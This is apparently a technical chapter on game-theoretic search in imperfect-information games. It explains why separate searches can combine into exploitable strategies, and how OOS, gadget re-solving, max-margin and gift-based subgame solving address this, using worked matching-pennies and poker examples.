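It may still be harmless, because an opponent who can't predict fresh random numbers in effect faces only the search's average answers. A programmer could make the search stateless by always using the same seed for the same information state and fixing the amount of computation. But this would make each random error permanent. If the search happened to return heads in both states, it would do so in every match, and an opponent could learn this by watching.

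### Programs that learn from match to match

A program can also be sound if its regret is bounded. A regret minimiser can be the player itself, updating its strategy after each match in response to what the opponent did, whereas in the CFR searches described earlier, the program plays both sides while it thinks. Let R_k be an upper bound on the player's total regret after k matches, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play. An equilibrium strategy would have earned at least the value of the game on average, and the best fixed strategy would have earned at least as much as the equilibrium strategy. The program's average payoff is therefore at least the value minus R_k/k. If R_k/k doesn't rise later, the program is (k, R_k/k)-sound.

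Šustr and colleagues give the bound as R_k/(2k), but this seems to be a slip. If a program can choose between payoffs of 0 and −1 in each match and always takes −1, its total regret after k matches is k. Its average shortfall from the game's value is then 1 per match, which equals R_k/k.

A program like this may be inconsistent with every equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, the only equilibrium strategy is to play heads half the time. A program that uses regret matching starts with this mix, but if the opponent picks heads in the first match, the program plays tails for certain in the second. An opponent who expects this can win the second match. The guarantee covers only the average, and it usually improves more slowly than under global consistency. If the second player in Coordinated Matching Pennies ran CFR against the first player's actual choices, one iteration per match, the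 bound from Zinkevich and colleagues would be about 5.7/√k after k matches. For 10,000 matches this is 0.057, compared with 0.0004 for a globally consistent program.

### When a tabularised strategy is a fair test

If a program's answers don't depend on earlier matches, its tabularised strategy describes it completely, and the table's exploitability equals the program's soundness. Strongly globally consistent programs meet this condition.

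If the search is randomised, the tester has to average its answers over many runs. This is fair if the program clears its memory after each match and draws new random numbers that the opponent can't predict. When a match contains several decisions, the tester must weight each run's answer by the probability that the program, in that run, plays its own earlier actions leading to the information state, as in the averaging step of CFR.

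The order of averaging can greatly affect the measured exploitability. In their 2019 work on Monte Carlo continual resolving, Šustr and colleagues describe two options. A tester can compute the exploitability of each run's table and average the results, which assumes an opponent who knows the program's random numbers. Or the tester can average the tables first and compute the exploitability of the average, which Šustr and colleagues chose as the more realistic option. Suppose each search in Coordinated Matching Pennies returns pure heads or pure tails with equal probability. The four possible tables are equally likely and have exploitabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The average table is (0.5, 0.5), which has an exploitability of 0. A large gap between the two numbers means the program depends on keeping its random numbers secret.

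Once the table exists, the rest is easy in a small game. For example, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) finds the best replies exactly by linear programming and reports how much each player could gain by changing strategy, averaged over the players.

Making the table takes much longer. If a search takes t seconds and the game has |I| information states, one table takes t × |I| seconds, and a randomised search needs many tables. Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting, has 936 information states. At one second per search, one table takes about 16 minutes. In experiments with Coordinated Matching Pennies, Šustr and colleagues averaged results from 30,000 seeds. That many tables for Leduc poker would take 325 days on one processor.

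One shortcut is to assemble a strategy from a limited number of matches and fill in the unvisited information states with a default. Šustr and colleagues note that the researchers who used this shortcut did not say whether it correctly approximates the full table.

A more careful shortcut is to search once per public state, since one search there can return a strategy for every private holding. The 2019 experiments did this because searching at every information state took too much computation even in their smaller games. The algorithm in *Student of Games* (2021), which plays games with and without hidden information, needs a further step because its earlier searches in a match affect its later ones. *Student of Games* fixes a random seed and searches the public states level by level from the start of the game. Each search uses the results of the searches that lead up to it, and the answers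 together form one fixed strategy. The paper repeats this procedure with several seeds.

Searching once per public state can also hide the problem that the test is meant to find. In normal play, the 2019 program drew 90% of its samples in each search from situations that matched its own private information. Šustr and colleagues had to switch this off for the test. With it on, a program that holds the Jack in Kuhn poker runs a different search from one that holds the King, and the two searches may arrive at different equilibria. A table made with one search per public state takes the strategy for all three cards from the same solution, so it can't reveal this mismatch.

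## How sampling and time limits lead searches to different solutions

Two searches can return incompatible solutions only if something differs between them. Suppose a program runs plain CFR on all of Coordinated Matching Pennies, always starting with equal probabilities and stopping after the same number of iterations. Both players start by choosing heads half the time, so every action earns 0, all regrets stay at 0, and neither strategy changes. The search returns (0.5, 0.5) in both s1 and s2, and these strategies are compatible.

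Searches in real programs are less uniform. They sample parts of the game, focus most of the samples on the current situation, stop when time runs out, and often start with data from earlier searches. Each of these can move a search to a different point on the line p + q = 1, or off the line.

### Sampled chance events

Suppose a solver samples four coin flips, three of which lead to s1, and then finds an exact solution for the game in which s1 has probability 3/4. If the first player picks heads in this sampled game, the choices match with probability 3p/4 + q/4. The second player is safe when this equals 1/2, so 3p + q must equal 2. The strategy p = 2/3, q = 0 meets this condition and is an exact equilibrium strategy of the sampled game. In the real game, p + q should be 1 but is only 2/3, so a first player who always picks tails wins 1/3 per game on average.

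More generally, let d be the amount by which the sample's share of s1 exceeds one half (1/4 in this example). The condition for safety in the sampled game becomes p + q − 1 = −2d(p − q), so the loss in the real game is 2|d| × |p − q|. The loss is larger for strategies that treat the two states more differently, and (0.5, 0.5) loses nothing however lopsided the sample is. With N independent flips, |d| is about 0.4/√N on average, or 0.04 for 100 flips and 0.004 for 10,000.

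Sampling more evenly reduces this error faster. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) replaces independent draws with a regular sequence at each chance event. The sampler starts at a random point between 0 and 1, adds about 0.618 at each visit, and drops the whole-number part. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, a value below 0.5 would lead to s1 and any other value to s2. If the sequence starts at 0.1, four of the first eight visits go to each state. The error in the frequencies then shrinks roughly as log(N)/N instead of 1/√N. With the same amount of computation, the method reduced the exploitability of MCCFR's solutions by about 28% in Kuhn poker and 25% in Leduc poker, but it made no clear difference in Liar's Dice or in endgames from no-limit hold'em.

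These improve single solutions but don't make separate solutions agree. A perfectly even sample gives p + q = 1, which still leaves p free. MCCFR also samples the players' actions, and this alone can lead two runs to different strategies. If the first player chooses heads in the first sampled match and the flip leads to s1, the solver records a regret of +1 for tails and −1 for heads in s1. Its next strategy then always plays tails there. Another run might sample tails first and do the opposite. Later samples push both runs towards p + q = 1, but not towards the same p.

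Sampling noise can also make a good strategy worse. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) continue training a neural-network strategy during play, using sampled games. In small games, this made weak starting strategies much better but strong ones very slightly worse, and they attribute the slight decline to sampling noise.

### Samples aimed at the current situation

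A program that has reached s1 needs few samples from s2, so it may take 90% of its samples from s1. MCCFR corrects for this by weighting each sample. Since each state should get half the samples, a sample from s1 counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a sample from s2 counts 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimates are still correct on average, and the condition for a solution is still p + q = 1.

The search's target changes the path the solver takes. In a search aimed at s1, the regrets for s1 grow in many small steps, while those for s2 grow in a few jumps nine times as large. A search aimed at s2 does the reverse. The two searches follow different random processes, so they may end up at different points, and their average results may differ too.

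Programmers accept this because aiming samples at the current situation helps when time is short. *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) tested different amounts of aiming. When thinking time was very short, sending every sample to the current situation gave the least exploitable play in a small poker game and in Goofspiel, a game of secret bids. In Liar's Dice, a dice-bidding game, this setting was the only one that did not improve with more time.

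### Stopping by the clock

Most programs limit the time per move, not the number of iterations. An iteration takes longer when the remaining game is larger, so a search in one situation may complete far more iterations than a search in another.

Suppose a solver with a certain random seed reaches one exact solution, (0.7, 0.3), after 10,000 iterations and another, (0.6, 0.4), after 20,000. If the program has time for 10,000 iterations in s1 and 20,000 in s2, it plays (0.7, 0.4) and loses 0.1 per match, even though both searches used the same seed. A fixed number of iterations would prevent this, but the program would waste time in small situations or run out of it in large ones.

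The time limit can also affect the strategy more directly. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. In a sample of 1,000 games, Obscuro searched for five seconds per move. Before moving, it removes from its mixed strategy every action, except the most probable one, that had zero probability in any iteration during the second half of the time budget. The timing of the halfway point therefore helps determine which actions Obscuro may play.

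### Data from earlier searches

A search can save time by starting from the regrets of an earlier one. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, these starting regrets can determine the result. If they favour heads over tails in the ratio α to 1 − α in s1 and in the opposite ratio in s2, the second player starts with the equilibrium strategy (α, 1 − α). If the first player also starts with heads half the time, every action of either player earns 0, so the regrets never change and plain CFR returns (α, 1 − α) after any number of iterations. If a search in s1 starts with α = 1 and a search in s2 starts with α = 0.5, the program plays (1, 0.5) and loses 0.5 per match.

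The starting regrets gradually lose influence as sampling adds new regrets to them. The solver still converges to an equilibrium, but different starting regrets may lead it to different equilibria.

Programs often reuse earlier searches in this way. At five seconds per move, Obscuro's searches covered an average of about 1.07 million game positions, about 181,000 of them from the previous search. The 2019 program of Šustr and colleagues could also keep its regrets and average strategy between searches. They had no proof that this was correct, but it worked better in most practical cases. The version that kept its data was less exploitable at first than the version that started afresh, but then improved more slowly.

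Reuse can also help searches agree. Kubicek and colleagues point out that when a program solves successive subgames in a match, the guarantee for the whole sequence holds only if each search continues from the network weights that the previous one produced. This keeps later moves consistent with earlier ones. But s1 and s2 lie on different branches and no match visits both, so searches there start from the same point only if both use data from before the flip.

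### When randomness does no harm

A program can use random samples without becoming exploitable. Suppose it draws one random seed before each match and, in whichever information state it reaches, uses that seed to run the same solver on the whole game. Each seed r then determines a complete equilibrium strategy (p_r, q_r) with p_r + q_r = 1. The program plays p_r if the flip leads to s1 and q_r if it leads to s2. Since p_r + q_r = 1 for every seed, the average strategy over all seeds also satisfies p + q = 1.

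If the runs are only approximate, their average strategy is no more exploitable than the runs are on average, because the opponent has to choose one reply for all seeds, and that reply can't gain more against any run than the best reply to that run would. The errors often partly cancel, but not always. Suppose that with half the seeds, three of four flips lead to s1 and the search returns (2/3, 0), while with the other half, three of four lead to s2 and it returns (0, 2/3). Both strategies play heads too rarely, and so does their average, (1/3, 1/3), which loses 1/3 per match, as much as each of them.

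The argument holds only if the solver does the same computation whichever state comes up. The solver therefore can't aim samples at the current state or use a time limit that allows different numbers of iterations. This requirement removes most of what makes search faster than solving the game in advance.

In Coordinated Matching Pennies it doesn't matter whether the program draws the seed before the match or when it has to move, because the second player moves only once. It can matter when the second player moves twice. In one variant of ordinary matching pennies, the second player plays heads by saying yes at two moves in a row, and a no at either move means tails. The first player sees neither answer. If the second player says yes with probability a at the first move and b at the second, they play heads with probability ab and are safe when ab = 1/2. Setting (a, b) to either (1, 1/2) or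 (1/2, 1) therefore gives an equilibrium strategy.

Suppose each search returns one of these two strategies with equal probability. With one seed for the whole match, the program plays heads exactly half the time. With a new seed at each move, it says yes with probability 3/4 at each move, independently. It then plays heads 9/16 of the time, so a first player who always picks heads gains 1/8 per match. Schmid warns against this mistake of averaging strategies separately at each decision. The fixed strategy equivalent to the one-seed program says yes with probability 3/4 at the first move and 2/3 at the second.

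In Kuhn poker, using a new seed at every move would do no harm if each run returned an exact equilibrium. Among the opener's second decisions, only whether to call with the Queen varies between equilibria. The opener always checks the Queen first, so every run has the same weight at that decision.

The argument also fails if the results depend on the state. If a solver always settles on heads in s1, the program's actual state, and on tails in s2, the program plays heads every time. No choice of seeds can help, because the solver's average strategies in the two states are incompatible.

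The next table gives the loss per match under the previous section's two ways of scoring a randomised search. The first, second and fourth rows are for Coordinated Matching Pennies, and the third is for the game with two moves. The first two rows assume that each run returns (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability.

| Seeds and results | Opponent faces the expected strategy | Opponent knows the seeds |
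|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole match | 0 | 0 |
| A separate seed for each information state | 0 | 0.5 |
| A new seed at each of two moves | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Any seed, but always heads in the current state | 1 | 1 |

An opponent who knows the seeds can exploit the searcher at least as much as one who doesn't, because they can choose a separate reply for each set of seeds. Keeping the seeds secret matters least when the searcher uses one seed for the whole match, because an opponent who learns it still faces a whole strategy from a single run and can exploit only that run's error.

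### Online Outcome Sampling

Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling built a search that aims its samples and stops by the clock, and presented a proof that it converges to an equilibrium. Their algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling (OOS), is for programs that have little or no time to prepare. It adapts outcome sampling, the version of MCCFR that plays out one hand per iteration. An iteration has four steps:

1. OOS decides at random whether to aim the iteration. It does so with probability δ.
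2. It plays out one hand from the very beginning of the game. If the iteration is aimed, it picks only cards and actions that can lead to the current information state, or, in another version, to the current public state.
3. If the hand reaches an information state that isn't in memory yet, OOS adds it and finishes the hand with random moves. The stored part of the game therefore grows by at most one information state per iteration.
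4. It divides the result by the total probability of sampling that hand, counting both aimed and ordinary iterations. With this it updates the regrets and the average strategy at the stored states along the way.

When time runs out, the program plays the average strategy at its current information state.

The ordinary iterations keep sampling hands that can no longer occur. These iterations are needed because of non-locality, which means that the right play depends on parts of the game that play can no longer reach.

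The corrections for sampling cause a further problem as the match progresses. In an example from Lisý and colleagues, only 1,000 of the first million samples reach a certain information state, so each of them counts 1,000 times. Once the match reaches that state, half of the next million samples reach it, and each counts only twice. The first 1,000 samples, made when the strategies were still poor, would then have as much total weight as the 500,000 later ones. OOS multiplies the later updates by 500 so that all samples count about equally.

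Lisý and colleagues prove that if δ is less than 1 and every action has some chance of being sampled, OOS computes an ε-equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, given enough time. Every possible hand then has a positive chance of being sampled, so OOS eventually stores the whole game. From then on it is MCCFR with uneven sampling, which converges. They called this property consistency and knew of no other online game-playing algorithm that had it. As late as 2019, Šustr and colleagues described OOS as theoretically sound.

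But the theorem covers the strategy that a single search computes for the whole game. The program plays only the part for its current information state, then runs a differently aimed search in the next situation. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sound Search in Imperfect Information Games* that these searches can converge to different ε-equilibria. They call OOS only locally consistent, which doesn't guarantee sound play in games with hidden information. Aiming at the public state doesn't solve this in general. It would make the opener's first search in Kuhn poker the same for all three cards, but s1 and s2 in Coordinated Matching Pennies are different public states, so their searches would still be aimed differently.

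The original tests could easily have missed the problem. As a shortcut, Lisý and colleagues assembled a strategy from 500 matches against a random opponent. Each search contributed its strategy for the current information state and, with less weight, for the states that could follow. Many entries in the merged strategy therefore blended the results of several searches, which can hide a mismatch between them. The exploitability of the merged strategies fell as thinking time increased.

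### The experiment with preset regrets

Šustr and colleagues showed that the problem can be large by imitating OOS in Coordinated Matching Pennies. They ran MCCFR with samples aimed at s1 to get p, and with samples aimed at s2 to get q, and averaged the results over 30,000 random seeds. After a million iterations, the individual strategies had an exploitability of about 0.001, but combining p from the first kind of run with q from the second gave a strategy with an exploitability of 0.17.

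More computation had made each run nearly perfect, but the program that combined them was about 170 times as exploitable. Sampling noise can't explain this, because averaging over 30,000 seeds removes nearly all of it. The sum of the average p and the average q was still 0.17 away from 1, so the results depended on the state. The exploitability is measured against the expected strategy, and an opponent who knew the seeds would gain at least as much.

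However, Šustr and colleagues chose the initial regrets to push the runs apart. They started the s1 runs at the equilibrium strategy (0.5, 0.5) and the s2 runs at (1, 0). If the runs had stayed at these strategies, the combination would have been (0.5, 0), with an exploitability of 0.5. The 0.17 they measured is about a third of that.

They argue that the preset regrets don't prevent convergence, because their influence vanishes with enough samples, and that a run could build up regrets of the same size by itself in fewer than 500 samples. But regrets that build up by chance would point towards heads in some runs and tails in others, whereas the preset regrets pointed the same way in every run. Without the preset regrets, OOS would do no harm in this game on average. Swapping heads and tails for both players leaves the game unchanged, so the average p and the average q over many seeds would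 both be one half. The experiment therefore shows that OOS can do harm in this game, but it doesn't measure how often.

Kuhn poker has no such symmetry, so nothing there guarantees that the average results will fit together. Šustr and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the opener, using separate runs for the Jack, the Queen and the King. The runs started at three different members of the equilibrium family, with γ, the probability of betting the King, equal to 0, 1/2 and 1 respectively. If the runs had stayed at these starting points, the opener would never bet the Jack, would call with the Queen half the time and would always bet the King. By the formula given earlier, this would guarantee only −3/18 of a chip per hand, compared with −1/18 in equilibrium. The runs did move towards equilibria, but the combined strategy was more exploitable than the worst single run across all seeds.

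## Re-solving a subgame against stored opponent values

Online Outcome Sampling searches the whole game again at every decision, and nothing keeps the strategy from one search consistent with the next. A program can instead solve only the subgame that play has reached, using numbers stored from an earlier solution of the whole game. The choice of stored numbers determines whether the subgame's new strategy is compatible with the strategy for the rest of the game.

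### Fixing the opponent's past play

The simplest choice is to store the ranges. The program assumes both players have followed the blueprint so far and solves the subgame with the blueprint's ranges. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving.

Kubicek and colleagues show the danger with a version of matching pennies that has unequal payoffs. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails, and then the searcher chooses. The searcher wins 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player picks heads two times out of three, and the searcher wins 2/3 on average.

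Suppose the blueprint is exactly this equilibrium. The search assumes that the opponent picked heads with probability 2/3, so heads earns 2/3 and tails earns 2 × 1/3, which is also 2/3. As in Coordinated Matching Pennies, every strategy is then a correct solution, including always playing tails. But always playing tails earns nothing if the opponent switches to always picking heads. If the blueprint is slightly inaccurate and has the opponent picking heads 66% of the time, tails earns 0.68 and heads 0.66, so always playing tails becomes the only correct solution.

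*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) describes a similar game in which the only equilibrium probability of heads is 2/3, but unsafe solving can return a probability as low as 1/3 or as high as 3/4.

Schmid explains the failure using rock, paper, scissors. Against the equilibrium strategy, the opponent's rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0. If the search returns "always rock", these values become 0, 1 and −1. Their average over the assumed range is still 0, so both strategies score the same in the search. But the opponent can switch to paper and win every time. The average doesn't protect the searcher, because the opponent controls its weights by choosing how often to play each move.

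### Building the gadget game

Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, store the opponent's values instead of the opponent's range. For each information state in which the opponent could enter the subgame, the program keeps one number: the counterfactual value that the opponent can get there with the best reply to the original strategy. During play, the program solves a modified subgame, the gadget game, which it builds as follows:

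1. A chance event deals the hidden situations that are possible at the start of the subgame. The probability of each is proportional to the chance that luck and the searcher's own earlier strategy lead there. The opponent's earlier strategy plays no part.
2. At each of their information states, the opponent gets an extra choice between following and terminating.
3. If the opponent terminates, the game ends and pays the stored value for that information state.
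4. If the opponent follows, the subgame goes on under its normal rules.

The starting probabilities have to add up to 1, so Burch and colleagues divide them by their sum and multiply the payoffs by the same number to cancel the effect. The program can solve the gadget game with any equilibrium solver, such as CFR. It then plays its own strategy from the solution and discards the opponent's.

The opponent's extra choice to follow or terminate replaces the assumption about its range. By following with some hands and terminating with others, the opponent can bring any mix of hands into the subgame. If the searcher's new strategy makes a hand worth more than its stored value, the opponent will follow with that hand. The searcher therefore has to keep each hand's value at or below its stored value.

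In lopsided matching pennies, let x be the searcher's probability of heads. Choosing heads is then worth −x to the opponent, and choosing tails is worth −2(1 − x). At equilibrium, both values are −2/3. Keeping the value of heads at or below −2/3 requires x to be at least 2/3, and keeping the value of tails there requires x to be at most 2/3, so only the equilibrium strategy, x = 2/3, satisfies both constraints.

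The same happens in Kuhn poker after the opener bets. Unsafe solving leaves the responder free to call with any fraction of the Queens. In the gadget game, the opener has a stored value for each card. The value for the opener's Queen holds only if the responder calls with every King and no Jack. The value for the opener's Jack then requires calling with at least a third of the Queens, and the value for the opener's King allows at most a third.

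### Why the combined strategy is no more exploitable

Burch and colleagues prove that if the program plays the gadget solution inside the subgame and the original strategy everywhere else, the combined strategy is no more exploitable than the original.

In the gadget game, the opponent can terminate at every information state and collect all the stored values. By playing the original strategy, the searcher can keep the opponent from getting more, since the stored values are the most the opponent can get against it. In equilibrium, the opponent therefore gets exactly this total. If the new strategy gave the opponent more than the stored value at even one information state, the opponent could follow there, terminate everywhere else, and beat the total. So the new strategy doesn't raise the opponent's value at any information state at the start of the subgame.

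The rest of the argument works backwards to the start of the game. What the opponent can get at an earlier decision depends only on the values that come after it. The searcher's strategy outside the subgame hasn't changed and no value at the entrance has risen, so the opponent's best option at the earlier decision can't have improved. The same is true at each decision back to the first move. Counterfactual values don't depend on how often the opponent chose to reach a position, so the argument also covers an opponent who changes their earlier play.

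If the original solution and the new one are only approximate, exploitability can rise by at most (n − 1)ε₁ + ε₂, where n is the number of the opponent's information states at the entrance, ε₁ is the error in the original solution and ε₂ is the error in solving the gadget game. If the original solution is exact, only ε₂ remains, and the program can reduce it by searching longer.

Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, kept the strategy for the first betting round and the opponent's values at the start of the second, and discarded the rest. When they re-solved the second round with the gadget, exploitability fell towards zero with more iterations, at CFR's usual rate. With unsafe solving, it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. The gadget slowed the search by about a tenth of a percent.

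### Agreement without communication

In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the second player searches, and the first player is the opponent, whose private information is their hidden choice. Suppose the program has stored values from an equilibrium strategy (p₀, q₀) and the flip leads to s1. This happens with probability 1/2, and a first player who picked heads wins 2p − 1 on average in s1, so the counterfactual value of heads there is (2p − 1)/2 = p − 1/2. The counterfactual value of tails is 1/2 − p.

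The stored values are p₀ − 1/2 for heads and 1/2 − p₀ for tails. Keeping heads at or below its stored value requires p ≤ p₀, and doing the same for tails requires p ≥ p₀. The solver must therefore choose p = p₀, regardless of its random samples or starting point, whereas an unsafe search could choose other values. A search in s2 likewise gives q₀, so the two answers add up to 1 even if the searches share no data during play or happen in different matches.

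If the stored values are too high by d, some of this freedom returns. The constraints become p₀ − d ≤ p ≤ p₀ + d, and the same applies to q. Both can shift in the same direction, so p + q can be as far as 2d from 1, and the loss can reach 2d. For example, values that are 0.05 too high can lead to a loss of 0.1 per match. If the solver stops early at a p that exceeds its limit by e, the loss can grow by another e.

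The protection disappears if each search computes its own limits. Suppose a search in s1 first solves the whole game, happens to find (1, 0), and derives its limits from that solution. The gadget then forces p = 1. A search in s2 does the same, but happens to find (0, 1) and gets q = 1. Both searches re-solve without error, but the program always plays heads.

The mistake is visible in the limits, which are 1/2 for heads in both states. They let the first player earn 1 in total by picking heads, although the game's value is 0. Limits taken from a single equilibrium strategy would add up to (p₀ − 1/2) + (q₀ − 1/2) = 0. The gadget enforces whatever limits it receives. Limits in different subgames are guaranteed to add up to a total the searcher can achieve only if they come from the same strategy.

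Sharing one set of values also isn't enough if the program's searches depend on its private information. Suppose only the second player sees the flip. Then s1 and s2 belong to the same public state, and the first player enters the subgame with one value for heads, p + q − 1, and one for tails, 1 − p − q. With stored values of 0, the gadget requires only that p + q = 1, so one search can correctly return (1, 0) and another (0, 1). If the program aims its samples at the state it is in, it might take p = 1 from the first solution and q = 1 from the second, so that p + q = 2. Šustr and colleagues warn that a program risks exploitable play as soon as its choice of strategy depends on private information. The program has to run the same computation whatever private information it holds in a public state, and use the same solution in every case.

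### CFR-D

To have values to store, the program needs a solution of the whole game, which may be too large to hold in memory. Burch and colleagues' algorithm CFR-D (the D stands for decomposition) computes the values without ever storing a full strategy. It divides the game into a trunk, which contains the early decisions, and many subgames. In each iteration, it does the following:

1. It solves every subgame, one at a time, using the ranges that the current trunk strategies produce.
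2. It uses the values at the entrance of each subgame to update the regrets in the trunk.
3. It adds these values to a running average and discards the subgame's strategy.

The trunk strategy and the average values are all that remains at the end. During play, the program re-solves whichever subgame it reaches.

Individual subgame solutions can still be incompatible during the iterations. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the trunk is the first player's choice, which starts at half heads. Any p and q are then correct, so suppose both subgames return heads. Picking heads is now worth 1 to the first player and picking tails is worth −1, so regret matching makes the first player always pick heads in the second iteration. Both subgames respond with tails. Averaged over the two iterations, heads and tails are each worth 0 in s1 and in s2, and a later re-solve against these averages returns p =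 q = 1/2. The incompatible solutions produce regret in the trunk, which changes the trunk strategy, and the average values move towards a set that one equilibrium strategy could produce.

If the trunk covers the first half of a game with S states, CFR-D needs storage on the order of √S. Burch and colleagues estimated that it would need less than 16 gigabytes for two-player limit Texas hold'em, compared with more than 200 terabytes for a complete strategy. However, CFR-D takes more computing time. It runs CFR's usual number of iterations, proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, in the trunk and again in each subgame at every trunk iteration. Its total work therefore grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much work, compared with four times for CFR.

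Re-solving can also improve a weak strategy. Burch and colleagues computed a Leduc poker strategy that treated certain cards on the table as identical, and it was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. When they re-solved the second round with all the cards distinct, exploitability fell to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000 iterations, while unsafe solving left it at 0.39. Unsafe solving did about 0.004 chips per hand better than re-solving when playing against the original strategy, as one would expect, because its assumption about the opponent's past play was true in that match.

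### Better solutions of the same gadget game

The gadget requires only that the new strategy be no worse than the old one. If the blueprint is poor, many strategies of very different quality meet this requirement.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with another version of matching pennies. The searcher wins 1 for matching the opponent's hidden choice and 0 for a mismatch, but can also forfeit and lose 1. In equilibrium the searcher plays heads and tails equally often and earns 1/2. The blueprint forfeits half the time and plays heads the other half, so it earns 0 against heads and −1/2 against tails. These results become the limits for re-solving, and all four strategies in the table stay within them.

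| Searcher's strategy | Against heads | Against tails | Exploitability | Smallest improvement on the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

So a solver can return the blueprint unchanged, including the forfeits, and be correct.

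The max-margin gadget, which Schmid and others developed, imposes a stricter requirement. The searcher must maximize the smallest margin, where a margin is the amount by which the new strategy reduces the opponent's value at one information state. To build the gadget, the searcher subtracts the stored value at each information state from all the opponent's payoffs there, removes the option to terminate, and lets the opponent choose the starting information state. The opponent picks the one with the smallest margin, so the searcher has to raise that margin. In the forfeit game, the only solution is heads 3/4 and tails 1/4.

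Schmid compared the methods in about 2,000 subgames from the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, starting from a strong poker program's strategy. With a big blind of 100 chips, the average margin was about 101 chips for max-margin, 9 for ordinary re-solving and −519 for unsafe solving. A negative margin means that at least one of the opponent's hands is worth more than it was against the starting strategy.

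Max-margin can also make the strategies from separate searches compatible again. In Coordinated Matching Pennies with stored values that are too high by d, the margins in s1 are p₀ + d − p for heads and p − p₀ + d for tails. The smaller margin is largest at p = p₀, so the drift disappears. This works only if the errors for heads and tails are equal. If only the value for heads is too high, max-margin chooses p = p₀ + d/2.

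### Counting what the opponent gave up earlier

Max-margin protects equally against all the hands with which the opponent could enter a subgame, even those that a sensible opponent would have played differently. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show why this is wasteful with a game called Coin Toss. Only the first player sees how a coin lands. That player can sell the coin, which earns 0.5 for heads and loses 0.5 for tails, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed. The first player loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. The second player can also forfeit and lose 1, which is never a good idea.

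The best strategy for the second player is to guess heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth as much as selling, and the first player averages 0. If the blueprint instead guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise, the first player can average 0.5. Max-margin changes this to guessing heads with probability 5/8 and tails with 3/8. The first player's best reply is to sell heads for 0.5 and play on with tails for 0.25, which averages 0.375. Playing on with heads is worth −0.25 to the first player, but making it that low doesn't help the second player, because the first player would sell heads anyway.

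Brown and Sandholm define a gift as how much more the opponent's best earlier option is worth than the one leading into the subgame. Against the blueprint, playing on with heads is worth 0 and selling is worth 0.5, so the gift is 0.5. Their method, reach subgame solving, adds gifts to the stored values. This raises the limit for heads from 0 to 0.5, so the searcher can concentrate on tails. With max-margin, the searcher now guesses heads half the time, and the first player averages 0.25. This is worse than the optimum but better than max-margin alone.

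Using gifts can make separate searches incompatible again, because more than one search may use the same gift. In Coordinated Matching Pennies with the mismatched blueprint (1, 0.5), heads is worth 0.5 to the first player and tails −0.5, so a first player who picks tails gives up 1. If the searches in s1 and s2 each add this whole gift to their limit for tails, the strategy (0, 0) satisfies all the constraints, but the program loses 1 per match to a first player who picks tails.

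If each search instead adds half the gift, the total added is no more than the first player gave up. The limit for tails rises from −1/2 to 0 in s1 and from 0 to 1/2 in s2. Max-margin then returns p = 3/4 and q = 1/4, which is an equilibrium strategy. Without gifts, the constraints would have forced the program to return p = 1 and q = 1/2.

Re-solving other subgames may lower the value of the option the opponent passed up, so the gift may be smaller than it looks. Brown and Sandholm's cautious version counts only alternatives that end the game at once, because their payoffs can't change. In Coordinated Matching Pennies no such alternative exists, so this version would count no gift and leave the blueprint as it is. In their poker experiments, they tried a bolder version that didn't divide gifts among the 1,755 possible sets of shared cards. It usually gave less exploitable strategies, but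 in at least one case exploitability increased.

### Estimated values, nested solving and Libratus

A weak blueprint gives the opponent high values, so the limits they set are loose. Brown and Sandholm therefore also tried replacing them with estimates of what the opponent would get if both players played well. A small model of a game can estimate such values accurately even when its strategies are poor. In one simplified form of hold'em, a model 0.02% of the full size produced a strategy for the first player that an opponent could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Yet the model estimated the second player's value in perfect play at 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of about 37.

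When the stored values are estimates, the new strategy can be worse than the blueprint. If every estimate is within Δ of the right value, max-margin solving produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing play only within the subgames. The proof assumes a game in which all actions are public. These values leave out the probability of reaching the state, so in Coordinated Matching Pennies, where that probability is 1/2, an error of Δ corresponds to d = Δ/2 above. The loss there is at most Δ, which is half the bound.

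The next table shows part of their results for a two-round form of hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Each blueprint merged about 1.3 million situations per betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, and the search then treated every situation separately.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
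| Re-solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Max-margin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Max-margin with cautious gifts | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Re-solving with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
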